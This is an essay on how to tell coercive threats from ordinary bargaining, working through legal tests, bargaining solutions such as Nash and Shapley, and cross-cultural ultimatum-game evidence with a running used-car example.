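Reputation and pride can have the same effect. If someone backs down, others may not believe their next threat, and many people feel they have lost face even if they never make another. A threat can also succeed when the speaker probably won't carry it out. In Elhauge's example, someone holds a gun to your head and demands a change to a contract. Shooting you would gain them nothing, but a 1 percent chance that they are deranged is enough to make you sign.

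The speaker can also change the payoffs beforehand. Suppose the caterer with no other job promises her brother $1,000 if she cooks for the wedding at the original price. Keeping to the contract would now cost her $400 overall, so she would stay at home. When she speaks to the couple, she is only reporting what she has reason to do. Schelling notes that when the commitment comes before the announcement, the announcement is "in effect" a warning. Elhauge calls it a contrived threat, because she would have made such a foolish promise only to pressure the couple. He asks what would have happened if threats had been impossible from the start, not what the speaker would do just before speaking.

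Whether a threatened act would happen anyway can depend on how far back we look. Suppose a man plays loud music because he enjoys it, and will turn it down for $10. The man next door dislikes loud music but plays it so that people will pay him to stop. The two proposals look identical if we consider only what happens after the men name their price, but only the first man would be playing music if nobody could pay him.

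The legal scholars Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar think courts should judge a threat by its credibility. As Elhauge reports their view, courts should enforce a deal made under a credible threat, because by the time the target has to choose, the threat is an unfortunate fact. If the builder really will stay away, the owner can't get him back with a promise of more money that isn't binding. Elhauge answers that enforcing the promise encourages the next builder to stop work. He adds that credibility can depend on the rule courts adopt. If a builder stops work only to get a reputation that will make future customers pay, his threat's credibility depends on whether courts enforce those payments, so courts can't use credibility to choose the rule.

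I find neither side's answer complete for someone already facing the builder, who would like to be able to pay.

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's rule is better for that owner, while Elhauge's is better for owners who haven't hired a builder yet. The choice between them therefore depends on how many threats a strict rule would deter.

### Armstrong's model of extortion

The researcher Stuart Armstrong distinguishes extortion from haggling by laying out the moves in order. The speaker can make a threat or leave things alone, which produces the default outcome. The target of a threat then surrenders or resists. If the target resists, the speaker carries out the threat or drops it.

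Armstrong's model counts this as a threat under three conditions:

- The speaker likes the target's surrender better than any other outcome.
- The target likes surrender less than the default.
- The speaker likes carrying out the threat less than dropping it, and less than the default.

A threat is extortion only if carrying it out would also leave the target worse off than in the default. Haggling normally doesn't meet this condition. Each side hints that it will walk away, but doing so would only put the other side back where it started.

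The car seller's demands show how much depends on the default. Suppose she stops a passer-by and says "$500 or I slash your tyres". New tyres would cost him $600, and slashing the old ones would cost her about $50 in trouble with the police. The table compares this demand with "$7,500 or no sale", listing the seller's gain first and the other person's second.

| Outcome | "$500 or I slash your tyres" | "$7,500 or no sale", default no sale | "$7,500 or no sale", default a sale at $6,500 |
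|---|---|---|---|
| Default | $0, $0 | $0, $0 | $1,500, $1,500 |
| Target surrenders | $500, −$500 | $2,500, $500 | $2,500, $500 |
| Speaker carries out the threat | −$50, −$600 | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |

The tyre demand meets every condition for extortion. If the default is no sale, the seller's demand for $7,500 is not extortion, because the buyer gains $500 by paying and loses nothing if the seller keeps the car. If the default is a sale at $6,500, the same demand is extortion, because the buyer loses $1,000 by paying and $1,500 if the seller refuses to sell.

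Armstrong stresses that the model isn't about fairness, since people can extort fair treatment. He also recognises that disputes often start with disagreement about the default. But in a sale, the obvious way to justify $6,500 as the default is to call it the fair price.

### Acts that make sense anyway

*Planecrash*, an online novel that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-wrote, contains a related definition. The people of an imaginary world called dath ilan have a word, roughly translated as "threat", for something a person would do only if they believed the target would respond to it. Exiling murderers isn't a threat in this sense, because it protects everyone else even if it deters nobody. Crucifying people for not paying their taxes is one, because it achieves nothing unless it frightens others into paying.

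Elhauge wants courts to make contrived threats unprofitable. In the novel, the targets do this themselves by refusing to give in, so nobody has a reason to threaten them. But they have to be careful about what they ignore. Readers discussing the idea have pointed out that a borrower who ignores "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house" will probably lose the house.

Eviction for unpaid rent seems similar, because the landlord can let the flat to someone who pays. Suppose the rent is $1,000 a month, a year remains on the lease and an eviction costs $3,000. If the tenant will never pay again, the landlord gets nothing by waiting and $9,000 by evicting and finding a new tenant, so "pay or leave" is a warning. But if the tenant will miss only one month, the landlord gets $11,000 by waiting and would lose $2,000 of that by evicting. A landlord who knows this and still says "pay or leave"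 is making a contrived threat.

Real landlords often seem closer to the second case. Garboden and Rosen (2019) interviewed 127 randomly sampled landlords and property managers in Baltimore, Dallas and Cleveland. They found that landlords avoid costly evictions and rely instead on the threat of eviction, using court filings to help collect rent.

This makes it hard to rely on the test alone. The landlord who threatens a tenant temporarily short of money is asking only for the rent owed. Many people would likewise allow a lender to say "repay my $50 or I'll sue", even if suing would cost more than $50. Elhauge sets aside cases in which the speaker may compel the act without any agreement, and an enforceable debt might be one of them. But that exception depends on what the speaker is entitled to, not on what the speaker would do.

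The test can also be too lenient. Imagine bandits who demand half of a farmer's wheat and would really rather kill him and take all of it than leave with nothing. They aren't making a threat by the novel's definition, and the farmer is better off giving them half. Other bandits then have a reason to pretend to be just as ruthless.

### When both sides insist on a better price

The test works best when there is a market price. A grocer who won't sell bread for less than $4 is giving a warning if the next customer will pay $4. Elhauge applies this even to a monopolist, who can sell to someone else at the monopoly price.

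When one side is cut off from the market, a usual price can help show what would happen without the threat. Elhauge imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a billionaire in an emergency unless he promises her $1 billion. She would have treated him at her normal rate if she couldn't have asked for more, so the threat is contrived. The passer-by who wants $10,000 to save a drowning swimmer is harder to judge, because there may be no normal rate for a rescue. It would also matter whether he was there by chance. Elhauge allows professional rescuers to charge enough to cover the cost of searching, since otherwise they wouldn't be there. He says the result depends on having "some known, desirable price baseline", and deciding whether a price is desirable takes more than predicting what someone would do.

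The used car has no such baseline, because neither side can get the $3,000 surplus from anyone else. Elhauge notes that this is common, for example, when an employee's skills are worth more to one firm than to any other, or when a shop is worth more to its present tenant than to anyone else.

If the seller couldn't insist on a price, she would accept an offer of just over $5,000, so her insistence on anything higher is contrived. But if the buyer couldn't insist on a price, he would pay just under $8,000, so his insistence on anything lower is contrived too.

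| Price | How far the seller has pushed it above her lowest | How far the buyer has pushed it below his highest |
|---|---|---|
| $5,500 | $500 | $2,500 |
| $6,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| $7,500 | $2,500 | $500 |

At every price between the two limits, both sides have made contrived threats. Elhauge concedes that the test is "not helpful" here. He would enforce whatever price they agree on, because the sale leaves both better off. This settles whether the contract is binding but leaves open whether $7,500 was too much to ask.

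An outside offer solves only part of the problem. If a dealer will pay $6,000, the seller can truthfully warn the buyer that she won't take less. The surplus shrinks to $2,000, but she and the buyer still face the same problem over every price between $6,000 and $8,000. Her whole demand would be a warning only if she had an outside offer of $7,500.

The ultimatum game raises the same difficulty. A responder who says "I'll reject anything below half" is promising to hurt both players, which is a threat by the textbook definition. If he cares only about money, he would accept any offer he had no way to influence, so the threat is also contrived. If a low offer would offend him so much that he would rather have nothing, he is giving a warning. The test can therefore classify the same demand for an equal split differently depending on how strongly the responder resents a low offer.

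Most people wouldn't accuse either responder of extortion. The characters in *Planecrash* also refuse some unfair offers, even when accepting would leave them better off, and they don't call it a threat. Readers have objected that this contradicts the novel's own definition, since the refusal makes sense only as a way to influence proposers. The usual defence is that the responder asks for no more than a fair split. This defence wouldn't apply to a responder who used the same tactic to hold out for nine tenths.

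The used car case needs the same kind of answer. Even if neither side could insist on anything, something would still have to set the price, whether a coin toss, a posted list or a rule of equal division. Under equal division, the car sells for $6,500, and the seller's contrived demand is for the extra $1,000. If the rule instead gives the seller five sixths of the surplus, the price is $7,500 and the seller is demanding nothing extra. We can't choose the rule by predicting what the buyer and seller would do, so we need a separate standard for how much of the $3,000 surplus each is due.

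## Step three: calculating a fair share

The usual argument for dividing the $3,000 equally is that neither the buyer nor the seller can get any of it without the other. Neither adds more to the gain than the other, so neither has a better claim to it. This argument leaves out need and merit. Equal division puts the price at $6,500 even if the seller is rich and the buyer is poor.

Some models also predict an equal split. In *Back to Bargaining Basics*, Rasmusen (2020) describes two people who each choose how tough to be. Being tougher brings a bigger share but makes the talks more likely to collapse. Whoever has the bigger share would lose more in a collapse and so has less reason to be tough, which pushes the two towards half each.

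Equal division is easy to apply when both sides' gains are in dollars. Game theorists also wanted rules for people who can't pay each other, who value money differently, or who bargain in larger groups.

### Three more rules

In the formulas below, u₁ and u₂ are what the two parties get from an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are what they get at the disagreement point. Equal division picks the best agreement at which u₁ − d₁ = u₂ − d₂.

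The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, picks the agreement that makes this product as large as possible:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

For the car, the product is (p − 5,000) × (8,000 − p), which is 2.25 million at $6,500 but 1.25 million at $7,500. A lopsided deal has a smaller product because one of the two factors is small.

Nash derived the product from four conditions, which Rasmusen puts into plain words:

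- Efficiency: no other agreement would make both parties better off.
- Symmetry: swapping the parties' labels changes nothing.
- Invariance: the units in which we measure each party's satisfaction don't matter.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if we strike out agreements that the rule wouldn't have picked, it still picks the same one.

When two people with the same attitude to money split a fixed sum, efficiency and symmetry are enough to give them half each.

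The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected in 1975 that, under Nash's solution, someone can lose when the range of possible agreements improves in their favour. Their own solution compares each party's gain with the most that party could have gained. Let m₁ and m₂ be the most each could get without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the best agreement at which

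(u₁ − d₁) / (m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (m₂ − d₂)

The seller could gain at most $3,000, by charging $8,000, and the buyer could gain at most $3,000, by paying $5,000. Each gets the same fraction of that maximum, so the price is again $6,500.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, works for groups of any size. Imagine that the parties join a deal one at a time, in random order, and that each collects whatever their arrival adds to the total. A party's Shapley value is the average of what they collect over all the possible orders. If v(S) is the total that a group S can produce by itself and n is the number of parties, we calculate party i's share by adding up the following over every group S that leaves i out:

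[|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The first bracket is the chance that exactly the members of S arrive before i, and the second is the amount i then adds. In the car sale, whoever arrives second adds the whole $3,000. The buyer and the seller each arrive second half the time, so each gets $1,500.

### Where the rules disagree

All four rules give $6,500 because the two parties can pay each other freely and value every dollar alike. Kalai and Kalai (2011) point out in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* that the main solutions for two parties coincide under these conditions.

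A limit on payments can make these methods give different prices. Suppose the law caps the price of the car at $7,000. Nash's solution stays at $6,500 because the cap rules out only prices that weren't the solution anyway, and equal division stays there too. But the cap cuts the seller's largest possible gain to $2,000, while the buyer's is still $3,000. The Kalai-Smorodinsky price falls to $6,200, which gives each of them 60 percent of their maximum gain. Whether that is fairer depends on whether the cap took away anything the seller was entitled to bargain with.

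Nash's solution and equal division can also give different results. In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. One makes $3 per customer and the other makes $1. If both go to the beach, they split the customers evenly and make $300 and $100. Their combined earnings would be higher if they separated, but each wants the beach.

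| Arrangement | $3 vendor | $1 vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the beach (disagreement) | $300 | $100 |
| Nash: toss a fair coin for the beach | $420 | $140 |
| Equal gains: the $3 vendor gets the beach a third of the time | $360 | $160 |
| With payments: the $3 vendor takes the beach and pays $160 | $440 | $240 |

The amounts for the coin toss and the one-third chance are averages. Once the vendors can pay each other, the rules give the same result again, and both vendors earn more than they could by drawing lots.

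### A dealer who offers $6,000

Even in an ordinary sale in dollars, people can disagree about the point from which to measure the surplus. If we treat the dealer's offer of $6,000 as the seller's disagreement point, only $2,000 of surplus remains, and splitting it equally puts the price at $7,000.

The alternative is to ask whether she would leave. At $6,500 she wouldn't, because the dealer pays less, so mentioning the dealer gives the buyer no reason to raise his offer. Under this rule, an outside option matters only if it beats the equal split, and then the buyer only has to match it.

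| Dealer's offer | Price if we split what remains | Price if the offer counts only when it beats the equal split |
|---|---|---|
| $5,500 | $6,750 | $6,500 |
| $6,000 | $7,000 | $6,500 |
| $7,000 | $7,500 | $7,000 |

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, complained that economists had often "naively" used outside options as disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula. Their own analysis of bargainers' behavior predicted that an outside option would make no difference unless a bargainer would otherwise take it. In their experiment, this prediction performed well against the conventional one.

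In a later study, *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, Kahn and Munighan (1993) also varied who moved first, the cost of delay and the chance that bargaining would end. The data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions. Players without an outside option demanded more than theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this.

Like Muthoo's predictions, these results don't show what bargainers are due. The seller can argue that she gives up $6,000 by dealing with the buyer, so they create together only the gain above that. The buyer can answer that she is charging him for a sale she would never make.

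The Shapley value gives another answer because it treats the dealer as a third party to the deal. If $6,000 is the most the car is worth to him, the seller's share is about $1,667, the buyer's is $1,167 and the dealer's is $167. The dealer would get his share without owning the car, just because the seller could have sold it to him, and few car buyers would think they owed him anything for that.

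### When a threat moves the disagreement point

So far the disagreement point has been fixed by circumstances, but Nash's 1953 model lets the parties choose it. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, describe the model as having two stages. Each party first declares a threat, which it will carry out if the talks fail. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the parties then divide the gains from avoiding it according to "principles of fairness".

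Suppose the seller could do the buyer $1,000 of harm at a cost to herself of $200, and he could do nothing in return:

1. If the talks fail, she loses $200 and he loses $1,000, a total of −$1,200.
2. A sale produces $3,000, which is $4,200 better than that.
3. Half of $4,200 is $2,100, so she ends up with −$200 + $2,100 = $1,900 and he ends up with −$1,000 + $2,100 = $1,100.
4. The price is $5,000 + $1,900 = $6,900.

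Kohlberg and Neyman credit Shapley with a shortcut. Let s be the largest total the parties can reach together, and let d be the lead that party 1 can secure in a contest where each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. Party 1 then gets ½s + ½d, and party 2 gets ½s − ½d. Here s is $3,000 and d is −$200 − (−$1,000) = $800, so the seller again gets $1,900.

In general, a threat to do harm h at a cost c raises the "fair" price by (h − c)/2. Slashing the buyer's tyres would cost him $600 and the seller about $50, so being able to do it is worth $275 to her, even if she never does it.

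Kohlberg and Neyman offer the result as an estimate of what a position is worth, including its holder's power to hurt people, and many of their examples involve corruption. When many people can produce nothing without one regulator's approval, the regulator's position is worth 25 percent of their output. Two regulators' positions are together worth 42 percent if both must approve, but only 8.5 percent if either can approve alone. If the single regulator would face a penalty equal to half the lost output for blocking approval without good reason, the position is worth only a quarter of what it was.

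We can reasonably use this method to estimate the size of a bribe, but not to determine whether someone is asking for one. If a buyer complained that he had to pay $6,900 under threat, the method would give $6,900 as his fair price.

### Splits that threats move less

One remedy is to say that the seller has no right to harm the buyer and put the disagreement point back at no sale. That works for slashed tyres, but it relies on the moral baseline from step one, which people dispute when the threatened act is lawful. Several researchers have therefore looked for rules that give threats less weight without first settling who has a right to what.

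One approach is to change how the parties divide the gains. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, imagine two parties who claim the same land. Before bargaining, each decides how much to spend on guns, which would help in a fight but leave less for production. The paper compares equal gains and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution with equal sacrifice, under which each party gives up the same amount from the best deal it could have had.

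If the parties are alike, both do best under equal sacrifice and worst under equal gains. Under equal sacrifice, what a party would get by fighting affects its share only indirectly, so each side gains less from guns and buys fewer. When the parties are very different or the stakes are low, no rule is best for both. A follow-up, *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, finds that equal sacrifice or equal gains can support peace without guns when gains from trade are large, whereas Nash's solution always leads to some arming.

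None of this helps the car buyer. He and the seller can pay each other freely in dollars, so the rules give the same price, and with the $1,000 threat in place equal sacrifice also gives $6,900. To lower his price, we have to change the disagreement point.

The pseudonymous writer Diffractor takes this approach in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, part of a series on the discussion site LessWrong. Diffractor objects that Nash's variable threats reward people for inventing new ways to hurt each other. Someone who finds a costless way to do $1,000 of harm can collect $500 for not using it.

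Diffractor suggests the disagreement point should be what the parties would do if the talks failed and each acted in their own interest. The seller gains nothing by spending $200 to hurt the buyer, so she wouldn't do it, and the price returns to $6,500. The idea resembles Elhauge's contrived-threat test, but it changes the fair share instead of deciding which contracts to enforce.

This requires giving up an assumption in Kalai and Kalai's solution, that having an extra option never lowers a player's share. Diffractor thinks we should give it up, and points to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel can expect the other to swerve, but would have to bargain over who gives way if the car had one.

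Self-interested parties can often act in more than one way when talks fail, and Diffractor admits to having no principled way to choose among these options. Readers of the post objected that a party who can commit in advance to doing harm will do it if talks fail, so a realistic disagreement point should include that harm. They added that when people do reach agreement, nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise.

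Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". For two parties, we work out the deal once with each party leading, then average the results. The leader chooses an action, knowing that the other party will respond selfishly, and can pay the other just enough to respond in the way that maximizes their combined total. The other party gets what remains of the largest possible total after the leader's share.

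If the car sale requires both sides to agree on a price, the ROSE value gives $6,500. If the seller also had a button that destroyed $1,000 of the buyer's wealth regardless of what he did, the price wouldn't change. But harm that falls on the buyer only if he refuses, which is the kind a conditional demand threatens, can still raise the seller's share.

The ROSE value also depends on how we describe the deal. For example, a baker has a loaf that he will throw away unless a particular customer gets it. If he decides whether to hand it over and she can only pay, his share is almost nothing, however much she wants the bread. If we describe the car sale in the same way, the price drops to barely more than $5,000. When the parties can't pay each other, there may be several ROSE solutions, so they would still have to bargain over which one to use.

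### The cheapest norm to keep

We can also ask which division a society could most easily get people to respect. In *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, Tatur (2024) considers two people making something worth $1. Before they finish, either could steal it and sell it for $0.60. A norm against stealing has to make theft unprofitable, through guilt or punishment by others.

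Suppose the norm gives one person $0.70 and the other $0.30. The person expecting $0.30 would gain another $0.30 by stealing, so the penalty must be at least $0.30. With an equal split, each would gain only $0.10 by stealing, so a $0.10 penalty is enough. If larger penalties cost society more, the equal split is the cheapest norm to maintain.

The answer can change with the kind of penalty, provided that the parties feel differently about risk. Suppose the car buyer is cautious and would be equally happy with a sure gain of $750 or an even chance of $3,000. (In the formulas, we use the square root of his gain.) The seller doesn't mind risk. Applying Tatur's results to their $3,000 surplus gives three different prices:

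| What happens to someone who tries to take more than the norm allows | Cheapest norm | Price of the car |
|---|---|---|
| They pay a fixed penalty in money | Equal division of the money | $6,500 |
| They run a fixed risk of ending up with nothing | Kalai-Smorodinsky | about $6,854 |
| They run a risk of ending up with nothing that grows with the amount they try to take | Nash | $7,000 |

A cautious buyer pays more under the last two norms because he is less willing to risk what he has. That makes sense as an explanation of which norms survive, but it is strange to say that he owes more for a car because he is afraid of losing it.

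Tatur's model suggests why a group might come to treat equal division as fair, but it also shows how an unequal norm could develop. If stealing the unfinished product costs one person $0.05 and the other nothing, the cheapest norm gives the better thief $0.525 and the other $0.475. People who grew up with that norm might sincerely call it fair. By the fair-share view, a demand for $0.525 would then be legitimate in their society, even though the person making it gets the extra $0.025 only because they are better at stealing.

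## What different groups treat as a fair share

The car buyer is more likely to judge $7,500 by what people around him usually ask and accept than to work through Nash's formula. The fair-share view of coercion relies on such customary standards, and researchers have looked for them in laboratory games, surveys and the contracts people sign.

### Offers and refusals

In the first ultimatum experiment, Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze gave pairs of players between 4 and 10 German marks to divide. Falk reports in *Bargaining experiments* that seven of the 21 proposers offered half and the average offer was 37 percent. When the players played again a week later, the average fell to 32 percent, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

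Later experiments gave similar results. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. The average offer was 40 percent of the money, and responders rejected 16 percent of offers. The share offered depended little on the amount of money, falling by less than six percentage points between the smallest sum in the data and the largest, which was worth about two months of a country's average income.

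*Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026) summarises several such analyses and adds the lowest offer that responders say they would accept, which averages 27.1 percent. We can convert these figures into prices for the car by treating the buyer as the responder in a game over $3,000.

| Standard | Buyer's share | Price of the car |
|---|---|---|
| Most common offer | 50% | $6,500 |
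| Average offer | 41.5% | $6,755 |
| Average of the lowest acceptable offers | 27.1% | $7,187 |
| The seller's demand | 16.7% | $7,500 |

The seller is asking for too much by any of these standards. But if she asked for $7,000, the buyer would get a third of the surplus, which is less than people usually offer and more than they usually insist on. The lowest offer people will accept seems a poor measure of fairness, because someone can accept 30 percent and still think it unfair.

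Offers are an imperfect measure too, because proposers may be generous only to avoid a refusal. Falk describes two experiments that remove this motive. In the dictator game, the second player must accept whatever the first gives, and when real money was at stake, the most common gift was nothing. In the impunity game, the responder can turn down their own share, but the proposer keeps the rest regardless. In the last five rounds, every proposer made the offer that pure self-interest predicts.

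Much of the generosity in ultimatum games is therefore an attempt to avoid refusal. But proposers have to worry about refusal only because many responders would rather get nothing than accept a low offer, so the refusals are better evidence of a shared standard of fairness than the offers are.

### Earned money, rivals and delay

An equal split is an obvious way to divide money that neither player earned. Güth and Kocher describe experiments in which people first bid in an auction for the roles of proposer and responder. Hardly anyone then split the money equally, and proposers offered about a third. They had paid about twice as much for their role as the responders had, so the split roughly matched what each side had paid. Proposers who won their role by scoring higher on a quiz also shared less equally.

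Responders also react to ownership. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, a review, cites an experiment in which responders who had worked for the money were more likely to reject an unequal split. In the car sale, the seller brings a car she owns and the buyer brings money he has presumably earned, so ownership doesn't obviously favour either of them.

Competition can make people accept splits they would otherwise refuse. In one experiment Falk describes, nine proposers made offers to a single responder, who could accept only the best one. Offers averaged $8.90 out of $10 at the start and soon rose to almost the whole sum. A person left with almost nothing seems to have less to resent when the cause is competition rather than one person's decision.

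Delay can have a similar effect. In *Gaming with Fairness*, Zwick and Mak describe a game in which two players take turns proposing how to split $20. Each round of delay costs one player $2.00 and the other $0.10. By their third game, a quarter of the lower-cost players who moved first demanded at least 90 percent. When players could also quit and leave both sides without a share, a quarter demanded at least 70 percent. The higher-cost players quit in only four of 108 games, but having the option was enough to get them better offers.

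People may also change their minds about what is fair as they learn a game. Zwick and Mak report an experiment by Ken Binmore and others in which people first played against robots programmed to settle on a particular kind of split. When they then played each other, they began with the split they had learned and gradually moved towards one that suited the bargaining positions. Binmore's group had earlier found that players defended their new behaviour as fair. But experience doesn't always weaken a fairness norm. Falk describes a two-round bargaining game in which players moved towards an equal split the second time, even though theory predicted a very unequal one.

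### Fifteen small-scale societies

Nearly all the early players of the ultimatum game were university students. In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the game among the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon. They made much lower offers than students did and almost never refused one. To find out whether this was a fluke, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, studied 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers in 12 countries, where 564 pairs played the game once, anonymously, for at least a day's wages.

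Average offers ranged from about 26 percent to 58 percent. Among students they are usually between 40 and 45 percent.

| Society | Average offer | Most common offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 58% | 50% | see below |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 40% | 0 of 51 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 30% | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 40% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 50% | 0 of 70 |
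| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 20% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 15% | 1 of 21 |

(In Lamalera the researcher showed responders invented offers, which were lower than the real ones, and they rejected four of 20.)

The Au and Gnau turned down offers above half about as often as offers below half. Henrich and colleagues connect this to gift-giving in Melanesia, where accepting a large gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt. The giver may later demand repayment at an awkward time or in an unwelcome form, such as political support. Someone who grew up with that custom can be wary of a 60 percent offer, even in an anonymous game where nobody can collect the debt.

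Other results resemble how people share in daily life. Lamalera's whalers divide each catch by strict rules among the crew, the sailmaker and many others. Successful Aché hunters often leave their kill outside the camp for others to find. The Hadza share meat too, but grudgingly, and some hunters wait until dark to sneak it home. Hadza players made low offers, which other Hadza often rejected.

To explain the differences between societies, Henrich and colleagues ranked them by how much people gain from cooperating outside the family and by how far they live in a market economy, which included the size and political complexity of their communities. Offers were higher where either ranking was higher, and together the two rankings accounted for 47 percent of the variation between societies. A person's age, sex, wealth or schooling predicted very little about their offer.

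People's local group affected their offers even between neighbours who intermarry. In Conambo, in Ecuador, the researcher paired Achuar and Quichua players at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same chance of a refusal. The Achuar offered 43 percent on average and the Quichua 25 percent.

The evidence that societies differ is stronger than the evidence that markets and cooperation explain why. Henrich and colleagues say they can't tell whether markets make people share more or people who share more take to markets. Their rankings were also subjective. The field researchers stood in a line and swapped places until they agreed on the order. The procedures differed somewhat from place to place, but that probably doesn't explain the large gaps between societies. When Henrich used the Machiguenga procedure with students in Los Angeles, the average offer was 48 percent.

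It is harder to say which group a norm belongs to. Hadza in the largest camp offered an average of 40 percent, and those in smaller camps 27 percent, although people move freely between camps. Oosterbeek and colleagues raise the same difficulty about countries. One comparison found higher offers in the United States than in Japan and another found the reverse, but each sampled only a city or so in each country. Their own analysis found no significant difference in offers between regions, although Asian responders rejected more offers than American responders did.

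### Later rounds and recent work

*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, 2010) reports a second round of experiments with stricter methods. The team tested 2,148 people in 15 populations, ten of them new, and measured market involvement by the percentage of its calories that a household bought. Each 20-point increase in that percentage was associated with offers about 2 to 3.4 percentage points larger. Muslims and Christians offered roughly 6 to 10 points more than other people, although that result was less certain in one of the three games. People in larger communities were more willing to pay to punish a low offer.

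The populations differed widely in which offers they would refuse. *Fairness Without Punishment*, by Henrich and Henrich, reports that most people on Yasawa Island in Fiji accepted offers of zero. The Russell Sage Foundation reports that most players in Hamilton, in the United States, rejected offers of up to 30 percent, and nearly 30 percent of them rejected offers as high as 40 percent.

This makes it risky to infer a norm from what people accept. Yasawans who accepted an offer of nothing may have thought it fair, or they may have thought it stingy but not worth a quarrel. The same doubt applies to the Machiguenga. Their most common offer was 15 percent, so the car seller's $7,500 would be an ordinary proposal by their standards, but they may have no rule about sharing with strangers.

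Recent studies have added children and much larger samples. McAuliffe, Bangayan and colleagues (2025), in *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing*, tested 535 children aged five to 15 in six countries and found that children in all six were willing to give something up to punish unfair sharing between others. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, surveyed 64,000 people in 60 countries and found that a society's economic, political and religious organisation is related to how much people's altruism depends on their relationship to the recipient. A seller, for example, may owe her cousin a better price than she owes the public. Anonymous games can't show this dependence because they measure only how people treat strangers.

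Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara (2025) found that people's own standards of right and wrong partly explain how they play such games. This makes it harder to appeal to what a culture treats as fair, because a responder who rejects an offer of 40 percent may be enforcing a rule that their neighbours don't share.

Jiménez-Buedo (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*. Some researchers have used the ultimatum game as a "social thermometer" to compare cultures without settling whether an offer measures generosity, fairness or sensitivity to norms. They also haven't shown that results from different places are comparable. Jiménez-Buedo thinks the games are useful for testing hypotheses but are not measuring instruments.

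I think this means the 26 percent isn't a direct measurement of what the Machiguenga consider a fair share. It could still be true that people in one place accept without complaint a split that most people elsewhere would refuse.

### The same offer with different alternatives

In all these games the proposer could have offered more. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested whether that matters. Their proposers had only two ways to split ten points. One was always 8–2, with eight for the proposer and two for the responder, and the experimenters varied the other across four versions of the game. Each responder decided whether to accept 8–2 in every version.

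| What else the proposer could have offered | Responders who rejected 8–2 |
|---|---|
| 5–5 | 44% |
| 2–8 | 27% |
| Nothing else | 18% |
| 10–0 | 9% |

Responders always lost two points by rejecting 8–2, and accepting it always left the proposer with four times as much as the responder. The four rejection rates still differed, because responders compared the offer with what the proposer could have offered instead. Two points seemed greedy when the alternative was five, and almost kind when it was nothing.

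This resembles choosing a baseline in step one, except that people compare the offer with the proposer's other options rather than with what would have happened without the proposal. A clerk who has to charge the sticker price is like a proposer with no alternative. The private car seller can name any price, including $6,500, so the buyer is likely to react as responders did when 5–5 was available.

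The size of the offer still matters to some people. Almost a fifth of responders rejected 8–2 when the proposer had no choice, so they were objecting to the split itself. More than half accepted 8–2 even when the proposer had passed over an equal split. The experiment shows which offers people resent enough to give up money to reject, but nobody asked them whether they felt threatened, and people can resent an offer without thinking it coercive.

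### Snow shovels and the usual price

Shoppers can rarely calculate the surplus from a sale. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, found that people instead compare the price with what the seller charged before. In telephone surveys in Canada, the researchers described a hardware store that raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of 107 people, 82 percent called this unfair.

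Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler explained such answers by a reference transaction, the price or wage that people treat as normal for a particular deal. It may come from a posted price, the market or the two parties' past dealings. Customers feel entitled to the reference price, and the firm to its usual profit. The firm may therefore raise its price to cover higher costs, but not to exploit higher demand. When the wholesale price of lettuce rose by 30 cents and a grocer raised the price to customers by the same amount, 79 percent of respondents found it acceptable.

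In two of their questions, a popular car was in short supply and a dealer raised the price by $200. When the dealer had been selling at the list price and now charged $200 above it, 71 percent called this unfair. When the dealer had been giving a $200 discount and now charged the list price, only 42 percent did. The buyer pays $200 more in both cases, but dropping a discount doesn't push the price above the one people treat as normal.

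The reference also depends on whether the two parties have a history with each other. A photocopying shop pays an employee $9 an hour, and similar shops start hiring people at $7. Cutting the employee's wage to $7 seemed unfair to 83 percent of respondents. But if the employee left and the shop hired a replacement at $7, 73 percent found that acceptable.

These judgments can conflict with a rule for dividing the surplus. Suppose a shovel costs the store $10 and a snowed-in customer would pay $60. Equal division puts the price at $35. At $20 the store gets only a fifth of the surplus, yet most people would call that price unfair because the store charged $15 the day before. A supporter of the fair-share view has to decide which standard a demand must exceed to count as coercive.

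The used car may have no reference transaction, since the seller has never sold this car. If similar cars in town sell for $6,800, the buyer and seller may both treat that price as normal, whatever the car is worth to either of them.

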